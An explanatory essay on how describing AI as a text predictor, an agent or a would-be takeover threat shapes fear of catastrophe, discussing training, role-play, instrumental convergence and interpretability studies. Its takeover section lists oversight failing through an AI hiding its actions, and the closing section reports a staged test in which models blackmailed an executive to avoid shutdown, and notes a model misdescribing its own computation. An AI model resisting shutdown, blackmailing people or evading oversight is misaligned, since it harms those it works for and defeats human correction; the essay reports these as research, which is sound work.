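# How public descriptions of AI affect fear of catastrophe and policy attention

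## Three ways of describing AI, and the terms needed to compare them

Most public descriptions of artificial intelligence (AI) present AI systems as statistical programs that predict text, as agents that carry out tasks, or as forerunners of an intelligence that could take control away from humans. Researchers have studied whether hearing such descriptions changes how much people fear an AI catastrophe, and whether it changes what governments do. Their subject is usually called framing, which means presenting something so that some of its features stand out, through the choice of words or of content. A description's accuracy doesn't determine its effect on listeners, because an accurate description can leave people with a false idea of the danger and an inaccurate one can push them towards a sensible policy.

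Suppose a company gives an AI system access to its code and asks it to find out why customers cannot log in. For twenty minutes the system opens files, runs tests, edits a few lines and reruns the tests, then reports that the login page works. Three employees are watching. One says the system is predicting the next word. Another says it is an agent fixing the login page. The third says that in ten years something like it will be running the company and nobody will be able to switch it off.

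The remark about the next word describes the mechanism by which the system outputs probabilities for the next piece of text. The remark about the agent describes how the company uses that mechanism. It also suggests that the system is goal-directed, meaning that it acts to bring about an outcome and changes course when an obstacle blocks the first route. The remark about the next ten years is a forecast about other, more capable machines, so examining this one could not confirm it.

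All three descriptions could be true at once. They seem to conflict mainly because people often add the word "just". Saying that AI is "*just* predicting the next word" adds to a description of the mechanism the claim that nothing else is worth knowing. This makes the description deflationary, meaning that it presents AI as nothing more than statistics, pattern matching or autocomplete.

### How a language model is made and used

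The central part of the system is a language model, a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They feed the model a stretch of this text, and the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The error is about 1.6 if that probability was 0.2, and about 0.5 if it was 0.6. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next stretch. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

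*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines language models by this kind of training alone, as systems trained to predict the likelihood of a token from its context, and traces the proposal to Claude Shannon in 1949. But a model that has had only this training is awkward to use, because it continues text. Given a question, it sometimes produces more questions, since questions often follow one another in texts such as exam papers.

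So developers keep training the model. People write sample requests with good replies, and the model learns to predict the replies, using the same arithmetic as before. Next, the model generates several answers to a request, and each answer gets a score, called a reward, either from a second model that imitates the preferences of human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The training target is now a higher score instead of the real next token, which was always available in the first stage but may not exist here.

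"Next-token predictor" therefore still exactly describes the output, which is still a list of probabilities over tokens, and the first stage of training. It is out of date as a description of everything that shaped those probabilities. Whether any of this can give a predictor goals is a separate dispute.

The last step is use. In a chat window, a person reads the model's output and decides what to do with it. In the login example, an ordinary program handles the model's input and output. When the model outputs text in the form of a command, such as one to run the tests, the program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to produce its next output. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, likewise describe so-called agentic AI as a loop that generates text, calls tools, stores intermediate results and repeats until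 it meets a stopping condition. An agent in the technical sense is a model in such a loop.

LaCroix and colleagues think that mostly the label is new, since planning loops and similar components are old. They are right about the architecture, but the loop does change the consequences of a bad output. A wrong token that would produce a wrong sentence in a chat window can delete a file when the model runs in a loop.

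### Where the three descriptions come from

The predictor description is as old as the technology, but its most famous public form is the "stochastic parrot" of Bender and colleagues ("stochastic" means governed by probability). They argue that people make sense of language by automatically picturing whoever produced it, including that person's beliefs, intentions and shared background, even if they have never met the writer. A language model's training text contains only the form of language, without the intentions behind it or the things it refers to, and the model stitches together sequences of words "without any reference to meaning". On this account, readers themselves supply the coherence they find in the output.

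*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier thought experiment by Bender and Koller that makes the same point. A hyper-intelligent octopus observes the messages that two stranded people exchange, learns to predict them and eventually impersonates one of the pair. It can manage small talk, but it fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it cannot observe.

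The 2021 paper is about the dangers of language models, so reading "parrot" as "harmless" reverses its meaning. Bender and colleagues warn of environmental damage from training, biased and abusive text, deliberate misuse, and people trusting fluent sentences for which nobody is accountable. They argue that the systems are risky partly because they lack understanding. Freire and colleagues add that readers sometimes take the metaphor to deny that language models have any capacities or learned structure, when it was meant more narrowly to challenge the step from fluent output to human-style understanding. The metaphor also dates from a time when GPT-3, the OpenAI model that produced the paper's main sample of fluent text, had gone through only the prediction stage of training.

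The contrast between tools and agents comes from an argument about AI safety that predates today's chatbots. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on making very powerful AI safe, for assuming that such an AI would have to be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (Karnofsky, 2012) gives Google Maps as a counterexample. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. It has no overall quantity to maximise, so tricking people would serve no goal.

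Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions with the same first step: calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a human, including the likely consequences and the next-best actions, whereas an agent executes A. Karnofsky thought that any program that does the calculation as a separate step could run either way, that most software already ran as a tool, and that a very capable AI in tool mode would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than one in agent mode.

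The distinction between tools and agents still fits present systems well, since the same language model is close to a tool in a chat window and becomes an agent once a program executes its commands. The hope that people would build only tools has held up less well. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools are at an economic disadvantage because a human who approves every step soon becomes the slowest part of the process. If the human accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software cannot more than double its speed. The essay adds that a system that can choose which data to look at and which experiments to run will learn more than one that takes its data as fixed. It also argues that even a tool like Google Maps acts on the world, through the thousands of drivers who follow its routes and change the traffic by doing so.

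Karnofsky had considered part of this. He wrote that some people expected developers to build agents to outrace their rivals, and answered that the remedy would be security measures against reckless builders.

In its modern form, the idea of AI as a rival to humans is older than the other two. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all human intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion". He thought humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early, but he also worried about controlling it. In his best-known sentence, he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile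 enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in full in the essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation).

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives two reasons why a highly intelligent machine might not be docile. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be wise or kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. People who might switch the machine off would therefore be an obstacle to almost any goal it had.

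That is the route to takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power against human wishes (loss of control is the wider term). From there the argument leads to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The argument assumes that AI systems have goals, but not that they hate people or are conscious. Bostrom states the convergence thesis for agents that already have final goals, and Karnofsky complained that the literature had built this premise into its definition of AI. The three descriptions therefore build on one another more than they conflict, since the takeover argument needs future systems to be agents in a strong sense, and the agents now on sale are predictors run in a loop.

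### One machine, several true descriptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances a person can take to predict what something will do. If you take the physical stance toward a chess computer, you look at what it is made of and predict, for example, that the screen will go dark if the battery runs flat. If you take the design stance, you assume the computer works as its makers intended, so you can predict that the "undo" button will take back the last move without knowing anything about the circuits. If you take the intentional stance, you treat the computer as having beliefs and goals, and you expect it to move its queen because it "believes" the queen is under attack and "wants" to keep it.

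Someone playing chess against a computer will do best with the intentional stance. Saying the computer is only electrons is true but doesn't help the player choose a move. Describing an AI as predicting the next token takes the design stance, while describing it as an agent trying to repair a login page takes the intentional stance.

Neither refutes the other, but both are open to criticism. Freire and colleagues read the intentional stance as a practical strategy with no implication about what the machine really is, so its success with a language model would not show that the model has intentions in any richer sense. The intentional stance can also predict badly. An AI system that repaired a login page last week will start from nothing today unless someone has saved notes for it, because its parameters do not change while it is in use. The design stance predicts this better than the intentional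 stance, which would suggest that the system remembers the repair as a human colleague would.

### Wording and content

Framing by wording means describing the same facts in different words. Freire and colleagues collect many examples, most of them about anthropomorphic language, which attributes human capacities such as thinking, wanting or deciding to a machine. "The system knows the answer" can become "the system's output contains the answer", and a model's "reasoning" can become its "intermediate computations". Critics of the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements have proposed "confabulation", "mirage" and "bullshit", each of which has its own connotations.

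Framing by content changes which facts people hear. One newspaper article about the login system might explain next-token training, and another might report that the system had access to customers' passwords. Both could be accurate. Communication researchers often call the choice of wording "equivalency framing" and the choice of content "emphasis framing."

The difference matters when judging an effect. A reader who grows more worried after learning about the passwords may be responding reasonably to new information. The increase in worry is harder to defend if it happens because an otherwise identical article says "agent" instead of "program".

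The word "agent" blurs the line. As LaCroix and colleagues point out, an agent in everyday use is autonomous, capable of deliberation and intention, and sometimes morally responsible. In the technical sense, it may be only a program in a loop. They coin the term "glosslighting" for using such a word in a way that evokes its everyday meaning while falling back on the technical one if someone objects. They stress that this can happen without any intent to deceive. One of their examples is Google's description of agents as software that uses AI to "pursue goals and complete tasks on behalf of users". The word is a practical problem for experimenters because replacing "program" with "agent" changes the tone and may also tell readers that the system can use tools. LaCroix and colleagues also claim that this vocabulary influences funding and regulation, but they base this on an analysis of terms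 and incentives and did not measure the effect.

### What studies measure

"Fear of AI" is too vague to measure, and studies that seem to disagree have often measured different things. Perceived risk is how likely or severe a person judges a harm to be. Concern is how worried the person says they are. Salience is how high the person ranks an issue among the problems they think are important.

Suppose a nurse puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in her lifetime at one in ten, which is a high perceived risk. She says she is "not very" worried because she sees nothing she could do about it, and she names hospital waiting times as the country's most important problem. Her brother puts the chance at one in a thousand but lies awake worrying about it. A poll that asked only for probabilities would make her look more worried than him.

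Policy attention is the time, documents, money and rules that governments and legislatures devote to an issue. It can vary independently of all the other things defined in this section. A parliament may pass a long AI law in a year when hardly any voters name AI as a top problem, and a government may do nothing about AI even when the public is worried.

The choice of measure can settle in advance whether talk of existential risk appears to draw concern or policy attention away from AI's present harms, as the distraction hypothesis claims. People who rate each harm separately can become more worried about all of them at once, but if they must choose which problem matters most, any increase in the share choosing extinction has to reduce the share choosing something else.

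## Can a system trained to predict text pursue goals or cause harm?

People who call a language model "just" a next-token predictor often mean to reassure. They rarely write their reasoning out in full, but it needs something like these steps:

1. A language model only predicts text.
2. Something that only predicts text has no goals.
3. Something that has no goals cannot threaten humanity.

Together, the three claims imply that no language model can threaten humanity. If any of them is false, the argument fails, though its conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

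The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks that describing AI as merely guessing words misleads readers, even when the wording is defensible. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, she complains that newspapers love printing this claim, which sounds technical and, if true, would let readers dismiss both Silicon Valley's promises and the warnings that AI might act against human interests. She criticizes a June 2025 article in The Atlantic in which Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models produce writing by statistical guessing, not thinking. Piper calls this "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely false as worded but leave well-informed readers believing something untrue.

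### What "only predicts text" can mean

The phrase "predicts text" can describe how developers trained a model, what its output looks like, or what happens inside it between input and output, and the description is not equally accurate for all three.

The phrase "trained to predict text" describes only the first stage of a chatbot's training. To show what a model does after that stage alone, Piper installed the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned under fire. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it continued the text with a story about a Mrs Taylor and an old question. Today's chatbots answer the question and attempt the verse. Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in AI comes from the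 work developers do after the prediction stage.

That conclusion is too strong. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so her comparison changes the model's size as well as its training. A good base model can also hold a conversation without further training. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a program places the user's words in a script that opens with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The model then continues the script, and the most plausible continuation is a helpful answer. One of Piper's readers made a related objection, that nearly all the information in a chatbot is already in the base model and later training only shifts the probabilities.

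The same reader insisted that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, which correctly describes their output. But after reward training, a probability of 0.3 for some token is the chance that the system will produce that token, and no longer a forecast of what a human text contains. Producing one token at a time also rules out very little, since a system can write a recipe, a proof or a command to delete a folder that way, just as a person can type a ransom note one key at a time.

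Piper argues that a chatbot does more than pick likely words, because it can write deliberately surprising text on request. This example doesn't support that claim, because surprising text is the likely continuation once someone has asked for it.

That leaves the internal process. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander took up the complaint, common among Piper's commenters, that later training only adds layers to a machine that basically runs on prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he replies that this confuses levels of optimisation. (Optimisation here means any process that adjusts something so that it does better on some measure.)

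Alexander compares AI training to the way humans evolved and learn. Evolution selected genes for survival and reproduction, but a genome cannot contain a person's native vocabulary or her mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, brains learn mainly by guessing their next sensory input, comparing the guess with what arrives, and adjusting the connections between neurons to reduce the error. This process builds a model of the world. For example, someone who meets a tiger can predict the next few seconds best if she has learned that tigers pounce. In the comparison, the AI company corresponds to evolution, next-token prediction to predictive coding, and whatever the trained network computes to her knowledge about tigers.

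A person adding numbers thinks about steps such as carrying the one. She isn't thinking about reproduction, even though evolution built her brain. Nor is she thinking about her next sensory input, although Alexander suggests that she learned addition partly because only addition predicted what her teacher would say after "three plus three is". Knowing what a system was optimized for therefore doesn't reveal the steps it follows. Finding those steps requires examining the system itself. When researchers studied how Anthropic's model Claude predicts line breaks, they found geometric operations that look nothing like a table of word frequencies.

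AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues that predicting text might require more than the word "prediction" suggests, using an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, which his doctor records. The doctor needs no theory of the disease to record the fever, but a model would need one to predict the word "fever" better than by guessing that coughs and fevers go together. The abilities of the people who wrote a model's training text therefore set no clear limit on how capable the model can become.

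The example shows that a theory of the disease would reduce the model's training error, but not that training will find one. That must depend on how many case histories there are and what the doctors recorded. Alexander's argument similarly removes one reason for thinking that language models cannot reason, without establishing that they can. One of his readers defended the post on these grounds, though Alexander goes further and says that the inside of an AI probably looks like a world-model, as a human's does.

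### Tokens and sense data

Alexander says the analogy between predicting tokens and predicting sensory input is very close but not exact, and leaves the differences for a later piece. At least three of these differences are important.

Text is a second-hand record of the world. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interviewer tells the linguist Emily Bender about a professor who joked that he also thinks one word after another. Bender replies that people always encounter the form of language together with some guess about what the speaker meant, whereas a model gets only the form. In lecture slides, she notes that babies need interaction to learn a language and that hearing it on television or radio is not enough. A baby can see the dog that the word "dog" refers to and her father pointing at it.

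A baby can also influence what she is predicting. If she pushes a cup off the table, she changes what she senses next and learns what pushing does. In the first stage of training, a language model has no such influence, because the next token in the text is the same whatever the model predicts. It gains some influence in reward training and much more when it runs in a loop with tools, so this difference shrinks as the model becomes an agent.

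The other difference is motive. One reader on Astral Codex Ten objects that talk of prediction leaves out why anyone produces the next word, and that people also generate and evaluate words before speaking. Another comment there gives "impetus" as what separates humans from AI agents. Evolution gave people hunger and fear as well as the ability to predict, and next-token training includes no obvious counterpart to those drives.

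Freire and colleagues observe that Bender's stochastic parrot argument works only if meaning depends on a link between words and something outside language, such as objects or a speaker's intentions. According to a rival theory, distributional semantics, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and a model trained on text has access to plenty of those. Freire and colleagues add that finding structured representations inside a model, such as the state of the board in a model trained on the game Othello, doesn't settle whether the model understands anything.

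The reassuring argument depends on the claim that a text predictor cannot have goals. It doesn't require settling whether the predictor understands anything, because a system might steer towards an outcome without meeting anyone's definition of understanding.

### How predictions become goal-directed behaviour

A written record might show an experienced booking clerk trying to get a stranded passenger from Lisbon to Oslo by Friday. The direct flight is full, and a connection through Copenhagen leaves too little time to change planes, so the clerk searches again. To predict the next line, a reader has to work out what would get the passenger to Oslo, because the clerk chooses each step that way. A model that predicts such records well therefore has to produce good next steps, regardless of how it works internally.

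Now suppose a program sends each booking command the model predicts to the airline and adds the airline's reply to the text. The program is then carrying out the model's predictions of what a clerk would do. If the airline rejects the payment, the text describes a clerk whose payment was rejected, and the model will probably predict that the clerk tries another card or another airline. The loop as a whole is therefore goal-directed, although nobody programmed a goal into the model.

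A base model will imitate whatever sort of person the text suggests, including someone who gives up on a booking or books the wrong month. Reward training can favour whatever led to a successful booking, even if no human clerk has ever done it. The model's behaviour then depends on which outcomes earned a reward as well as on what people tend to write.

Whether such a loop completes a task depends on how reliable each step is. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and failures are independent. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

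| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Someone who reads single answers in a chat window might barely notice accuracy improving from 90% to 99%. But when a model works in a loop, the same improvement lets a system that used to fail most runs usually finish. At 90% per step, a run is more likely than not to have failed by the seventh step, and a failed run doesn't look much like the pursuit of a goal. This may be one reason people who tried weaker models concluded that text predictors cannot pursue goals.

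The calculation leaves out recovery from errors. Suppose a system notices every failure and gets one more attempt, again with a 90% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 99%, and the 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time. In this example, noticing failures and retrying helps as much as cutting the error rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%. Recovery is less reliable in practice, because a second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first, and an unnoticed mistake can spoil every later step.

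Users report mixed results when they give AI systems tasks. Piper describes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, finding a screenshot of an error message on her computer, working out why her modified video game had crashed and fixing it while she did her job. One of The Argument's readers asked a Claude model to add a major feature to some software and thought the result was at best break-even, because the subtler bugs took so long to find. These are only two anecdotes, but in both the system was pursuing a task, though the users differed in how well they thought it did.

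### Whose goals are they?

A natural reply is that getting to Oslo was the clerk's goal, not the model's. Shanahan and colleagues, who develop this view most fully, say that a dialogue agent acts, but not "for itself". It plays a character that the opening script sketches and the conversation fills in. They compare it to an improvising performer rather than a scripted actor, who would know the part in advance.

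Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate how a language model differs from a person. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model asked to do the same doesn't commit to one. It just gives answers consistent with its earlier answers. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the characters a model plays work the same way. At any point, many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

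A chatbot can talk about wanting to survive without there being anyone who wants to. Its training text is full of people who fear death and fictional machines that fight to stay switched on, so it may well write similar things when a conversation threatens the character it is playing. It is unclear what such a character would try to save. Shanahan and colleagues suggest it could be the servers it runs on, the process that serves all current users, the one conversation in progress, or a saved state that somebody could restart later.

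Freire and colleagues also find no strong evidence that AI systems have intentions in a fuller sense. In their view, one relevant factor is whether a system generates its own goals and motivations.

Whether a system has a goal of its own or only plays a character that has one matters for deciding whom to blame, and perhaps for deciding whether the machine deserves moral consideration, but it makes little difference to the victim. Shanahan and colleagues note that if an agent can send email or use a bank account, a person it tricks into sending real money will take no comfort from hearing that the agent was only playing a role. Once role-play has effects like this, they write, the distinction "starts to look a little moot".

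The objection implies that a borrowed goal should shift when the conversation shifts and disappear when it ends. If a system pursued the same aim for months across thousands of unrelated conversations, improvisation would be a poor explanation. But Shanahan and colleagues mention that a model playing twenty questions could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. An agent that keeps notes could hold on to a goal in the same way.

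Their role-play account is mainly about base models. They say it is unclear whether the account still holds after reinforcement learning, or training with rewards, and that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. The models that companies now sell as agents have had a great deal of this training. So role-play is a good explanation of how a predictor can start to behave as if it had goals, but it is less certain that it explains how these agents behave.

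### Harm without goals

Even if a language model has no goals in any sense, whether it can threaten humanity depends on what "threaten" means. The word can imply intent, as when a burglar threatens a household, or just danger, as when a cracked dam threatens the town below it.

Often a person will supply the goal, so a model can contribute to harm whether or not it has goals of its own. A fraudster can have a model write ten thousand personal letters in the time he once took to write one. Someone else might ask it to find weaknesses in a power company's software or help grow a dangerous virus. How much the model helps depends on how capable it is and on what else the person needs, such as money or a laboratory.

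A model can also cause harm through errors, without pursuing a goal. A doctor who misreads one scan in a hundred will harm some of her patients. If a thousand hospitals use a model with the same error rate on a total of five million scans, it will misread 50,000 of them. It may also misread the same kind of scan everywhere, in which case a second opinion from another hospital using the same model won't catch the error.

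In a blog post about Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con*, Wink (2026) mentions a real predictor that critics accuse of doing harm. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool only produces scores for reports of child neglect in Pittsburgh. The scores were meant to help investigators decide, but critics say the tool can worsen racial disparities and contribute to the separation of families, because high scores attract investigations. Wink only summarises this criticism, so the case illustrates how a score can do harm without establishing how much harm this tool did.

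Recommendation systems influence the data they are later trained on. A typical system predicts how likely a particular user is to watch each video to the end, and a program puts the most promising one at the top of the screen. The user watches it and may come to like that sort of video more, and the company then trains the next version on the resulting data. If alarming videos hold people's attention, the system will show more of them, even though neither the model nor anyone at the company has the goal of alarming people. Researchers disagree about how much harm actual recommendation systems have done in this way.

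These examples fall far short of human extinction, but the size of a harm depends partly on what people connect a system to. A program that classifies radar signals as missiles or birds has no goals, yet if a nuclear command trusted it, one false alarm could start a war. The claim that something without goals cannot threaten humanity is therefore false, even if the rest of the reassuring argument is true.

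A system without goals could still be dangerous, but it would not resist repair. Once engineers find a fault in a radar program, for example, they can fix it without the program trying to stop them.

### From "agent" to "takeover"

People who fear an AI takeover fear a system that looks for ways around its operators. Some of them infer this behavior from little more than the fact that AI systems are now agents, but Piper does not. She writes that there are reasons to think AI will never develop the kind of will that could turn against humanity, as well as reasons to call a member of Congress. One of her readers welcomed this, having seen many people treat the refutation of the "stochastic parrot" description as proof that superintelligence will arrive within ten years.

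In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) play clips from a panel that US Senator Bernie Sanders held on AI as an existential threat. In one clip, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, tells people to go to the zoo in Washington and ask whether the smartest species is in the cages. In another, the AI researcher David Krueger says that the worry about losing control of AI is about agents, not chatbots. He argues that companies want systems that can do everything people can do, and that such systems could act for long periods without human oversight.

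The booking loop is an agent, but it is not going to take over anything. A system that did would need several other properties.

A system would pursue survival and resources in the way Bostrom describes only if it had final goals that outlast its task. The booking loop stops when the passenger has a ticket, so staying in operation is useful to it only until then. Lasting goals might arise in training, or somebody might assign a task that never finishes, such as keeping a company profitable. Krueger's remark about what companies are trying to build is relevant here because customers will pay for agents that can work unattended for months.

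Those aims would also have to conflict with what people want, to the point where bypassing people worked better than cooperating with them. Most tasks don't create such a conflict, but a careless objective might, and so might imitation of the training text. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the machine that turns on humans to save itself is a stock character, found in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the *Terminator* films and *Ex Machina*, and that a model's training text contains many examples of it. They see a danger that "life will imitate art, quite literally". If they are right, public stories about AI can affect how AI systems behave as well as how much people fear them.

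The system would also have to be capable enough to succeed. Taking power from people who are trying to keep it would presumably require a very large number of steps. In the simple calculation above, a plan of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable, but only about once in 23,000 attempts if each step is 99% reliable. Opposition would lower the odds of success, while recovery from mistakes and cooperation between many copies of the system would raise them.

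Tegmark's zoo analogy leaves out most of this. Hanna objects that greater intelligence doesn't by itself lead to domination, and that the cages exist because humans wanted to put animals in them. She is right that domination doesn't follow from intelligence alone. The zoo is evidence that intelligence makes domination possible for a species that already wants it. Bender adds that many viruses and bacteria could kill humans. That is true, but it suggests that machines could be dangerous even if she is right to doubt their intelligence.

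Finally, oversight would have to fail. People can read an agent's logs, withdraw its permissions or switch it off. These checks could fail if the system hid what it was doing, or if a company under pressure from competitors dropped them to save time.

Suppose someone gives each of these four conditions a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance of all four is then about 6%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and multiplying chances this way can give a result that is too high or too low. Dividing an argument into more steps tends to make its conclusion look less likely, because few people will put any step at 100%. The result can also be too low if thousands of different agents are in use, because only one of them has to meet all four conditions. Still, the example shows how much the answer depends on things that the word "agent"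 doesn't specify.

### The objections of Bender, Mitchell and other critics

Bender and Hanna make a more basic objection, that the takeover argument is about machines when it should be about people. Bender describes the agents Krueger mentions as "synthetic text extruding machines" that someone has connected to other software, so that random actions take place in the world. People decide to make every one of those connections, as when a hospital lets a model order drugs or a ministry lets one reject benefit claims. Hanna accuses Krueger of displacing accountability because he dwells on the autonomy of the tools and says little about the critical systems to which officials and companies attach them.

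Nathalie Maréchal, a policy researcher and guest on the episode, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which campaigners against AI often use as a comparison. Nuclear weapons exist, and governments have tested them. Nobody thinks the bombs have agency, so arguments about them are about the people who build them and might use them. She says that people discussing superintelligence attribute all the agency to an imaginary future being and overlook those who make money from AI.

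The critics also object to the priorities that follow. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited the stochastic parrots paper. The paper's listed authors replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Hanna is director of research. They wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said that fearmongering about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadows them (DAIR, 2023).

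Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors and by then chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized the letter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said it took many questionable ideas for granted and promoted a story about AI that benefits the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added. Reuters noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

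Bender and Hanna also describe how promises about AI can cause harm even if the technology isn't capable. According to a review of *The AI Con* in The Philosophical Salon, they show how the promise of a robot doctor or teacher makes a shortage of human ones seem normal and provides an excuse for further cuts. If a government closes a clinic because of what AI will supposedly do, patients lose their doctor whether or not the AI ever works.

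These critics accept something close to the reassuring argument's first two claims, that language models only produce likely text and have no goals, but they have spent years arguing against the third.

Their case against takeover argues well that intelligence does not by itself lead to domination, and that somebody has to grant an agent its powers. Its weak point is the word "random", which, like "agent", suggests more in everyday use than its technical meaning supports. In the 2025 interview, Bender explains that "stochastic" means randomised according to a probability distribution, and says that a model's output is true or useful only by chance. If a model chose between two options at each step by tossing a coin, it would get 20 steps right about once in a million attempts. A model that gives a working option a probability of 0.99 at each step is random only in the technical sense, and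 it would get all 20 right about four times out of five.

People can hold companies accountable for what a machine does and still worry about the machine's behavior. Bender concedes that Krueger seems to hold the technology companies partly responsible. If a firm gives an agent access to its customers' accounts and the agent empties one, the firm is to blame, but its engineers still need to find out why the agent did it and whether it would do it again.

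## What models have been observed to do, and how each description accounts for it

Engineers who want to know why a model did something can trace the computation inside it, stage a situation and vary the details, or reconstruct events from records. Tracing gives the most reliable answers, but so far mostly on tasks about as small as finding a rhyme. Records of real incidents cover behaviour that matters much more, but they consist largely of text the models wrote.

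### Rhymes and line breaks

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They broke its internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept. To see how the features affected one another, they built a more readable network that imitated the model's internal steps. They then checked the results by altering features in the real model.

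In one test, the model was given a line ending in "grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had output any of the second line. They had expected the model to look for a rhyme only on reaching the last word, in which case no sign of "rabbit" should have appeared before then. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though this doesn't rhyme.

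The researchers measured an early pattern and showed that changing it changed both the last word and the words leading to it. They interpret this as planning, which is reasonable if planning means that something representing a later word shapes the earlier ones, but the experiment doesn't show that the model deliberates. They also say that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The couplet shows that a next-token predictor can plan ahead in this sense, but not how often it does.

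In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how the same model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, not an image of the page, so it must calculate whether the next word will fit. The researchers found that it keeps a running count of the characters in the current line, represented as a position along a curve in a space of several dimensions. It represents the line width similarly, and parts of the network rotate one curve against the other to detect when the line is nearly full. The model then compares the remaining room with the length of the next word. Editing the internal count changed where the model predicted a break, and certain odd character strings disrupted the count.

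The model learned to count characters without being programmed to, because counting reduces prediction error in wrapped text. Both studies are evidence against the idea that a predictor only looks up which word usually follows the last few, but neither found a goal beyond the text the model was writing.

In the 2025 study of features, when the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. A model's account of its own workings can therefore be plausible but not match the computation.

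### Staged tests

In June 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, the best-known staged test of whether models will act against the people they work for. They placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them read sensitive information and send emails without approval. Then they threatened to replace each model with a newer version, or changed the company's direction so that it conflicted with the model's goal.

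In the most famous scenario, the model is given company emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling the models not to do such things lowered the rates, but not to zero.

Critics had good reason to call the scenario contrived. The emails contained both a secret and a threat, and the researchers had deliberately removed the milder options. A model trained on thrillers could predict what comes next as easily as someone who reads them. On the role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues, the model may only have been continuing the story it was given.

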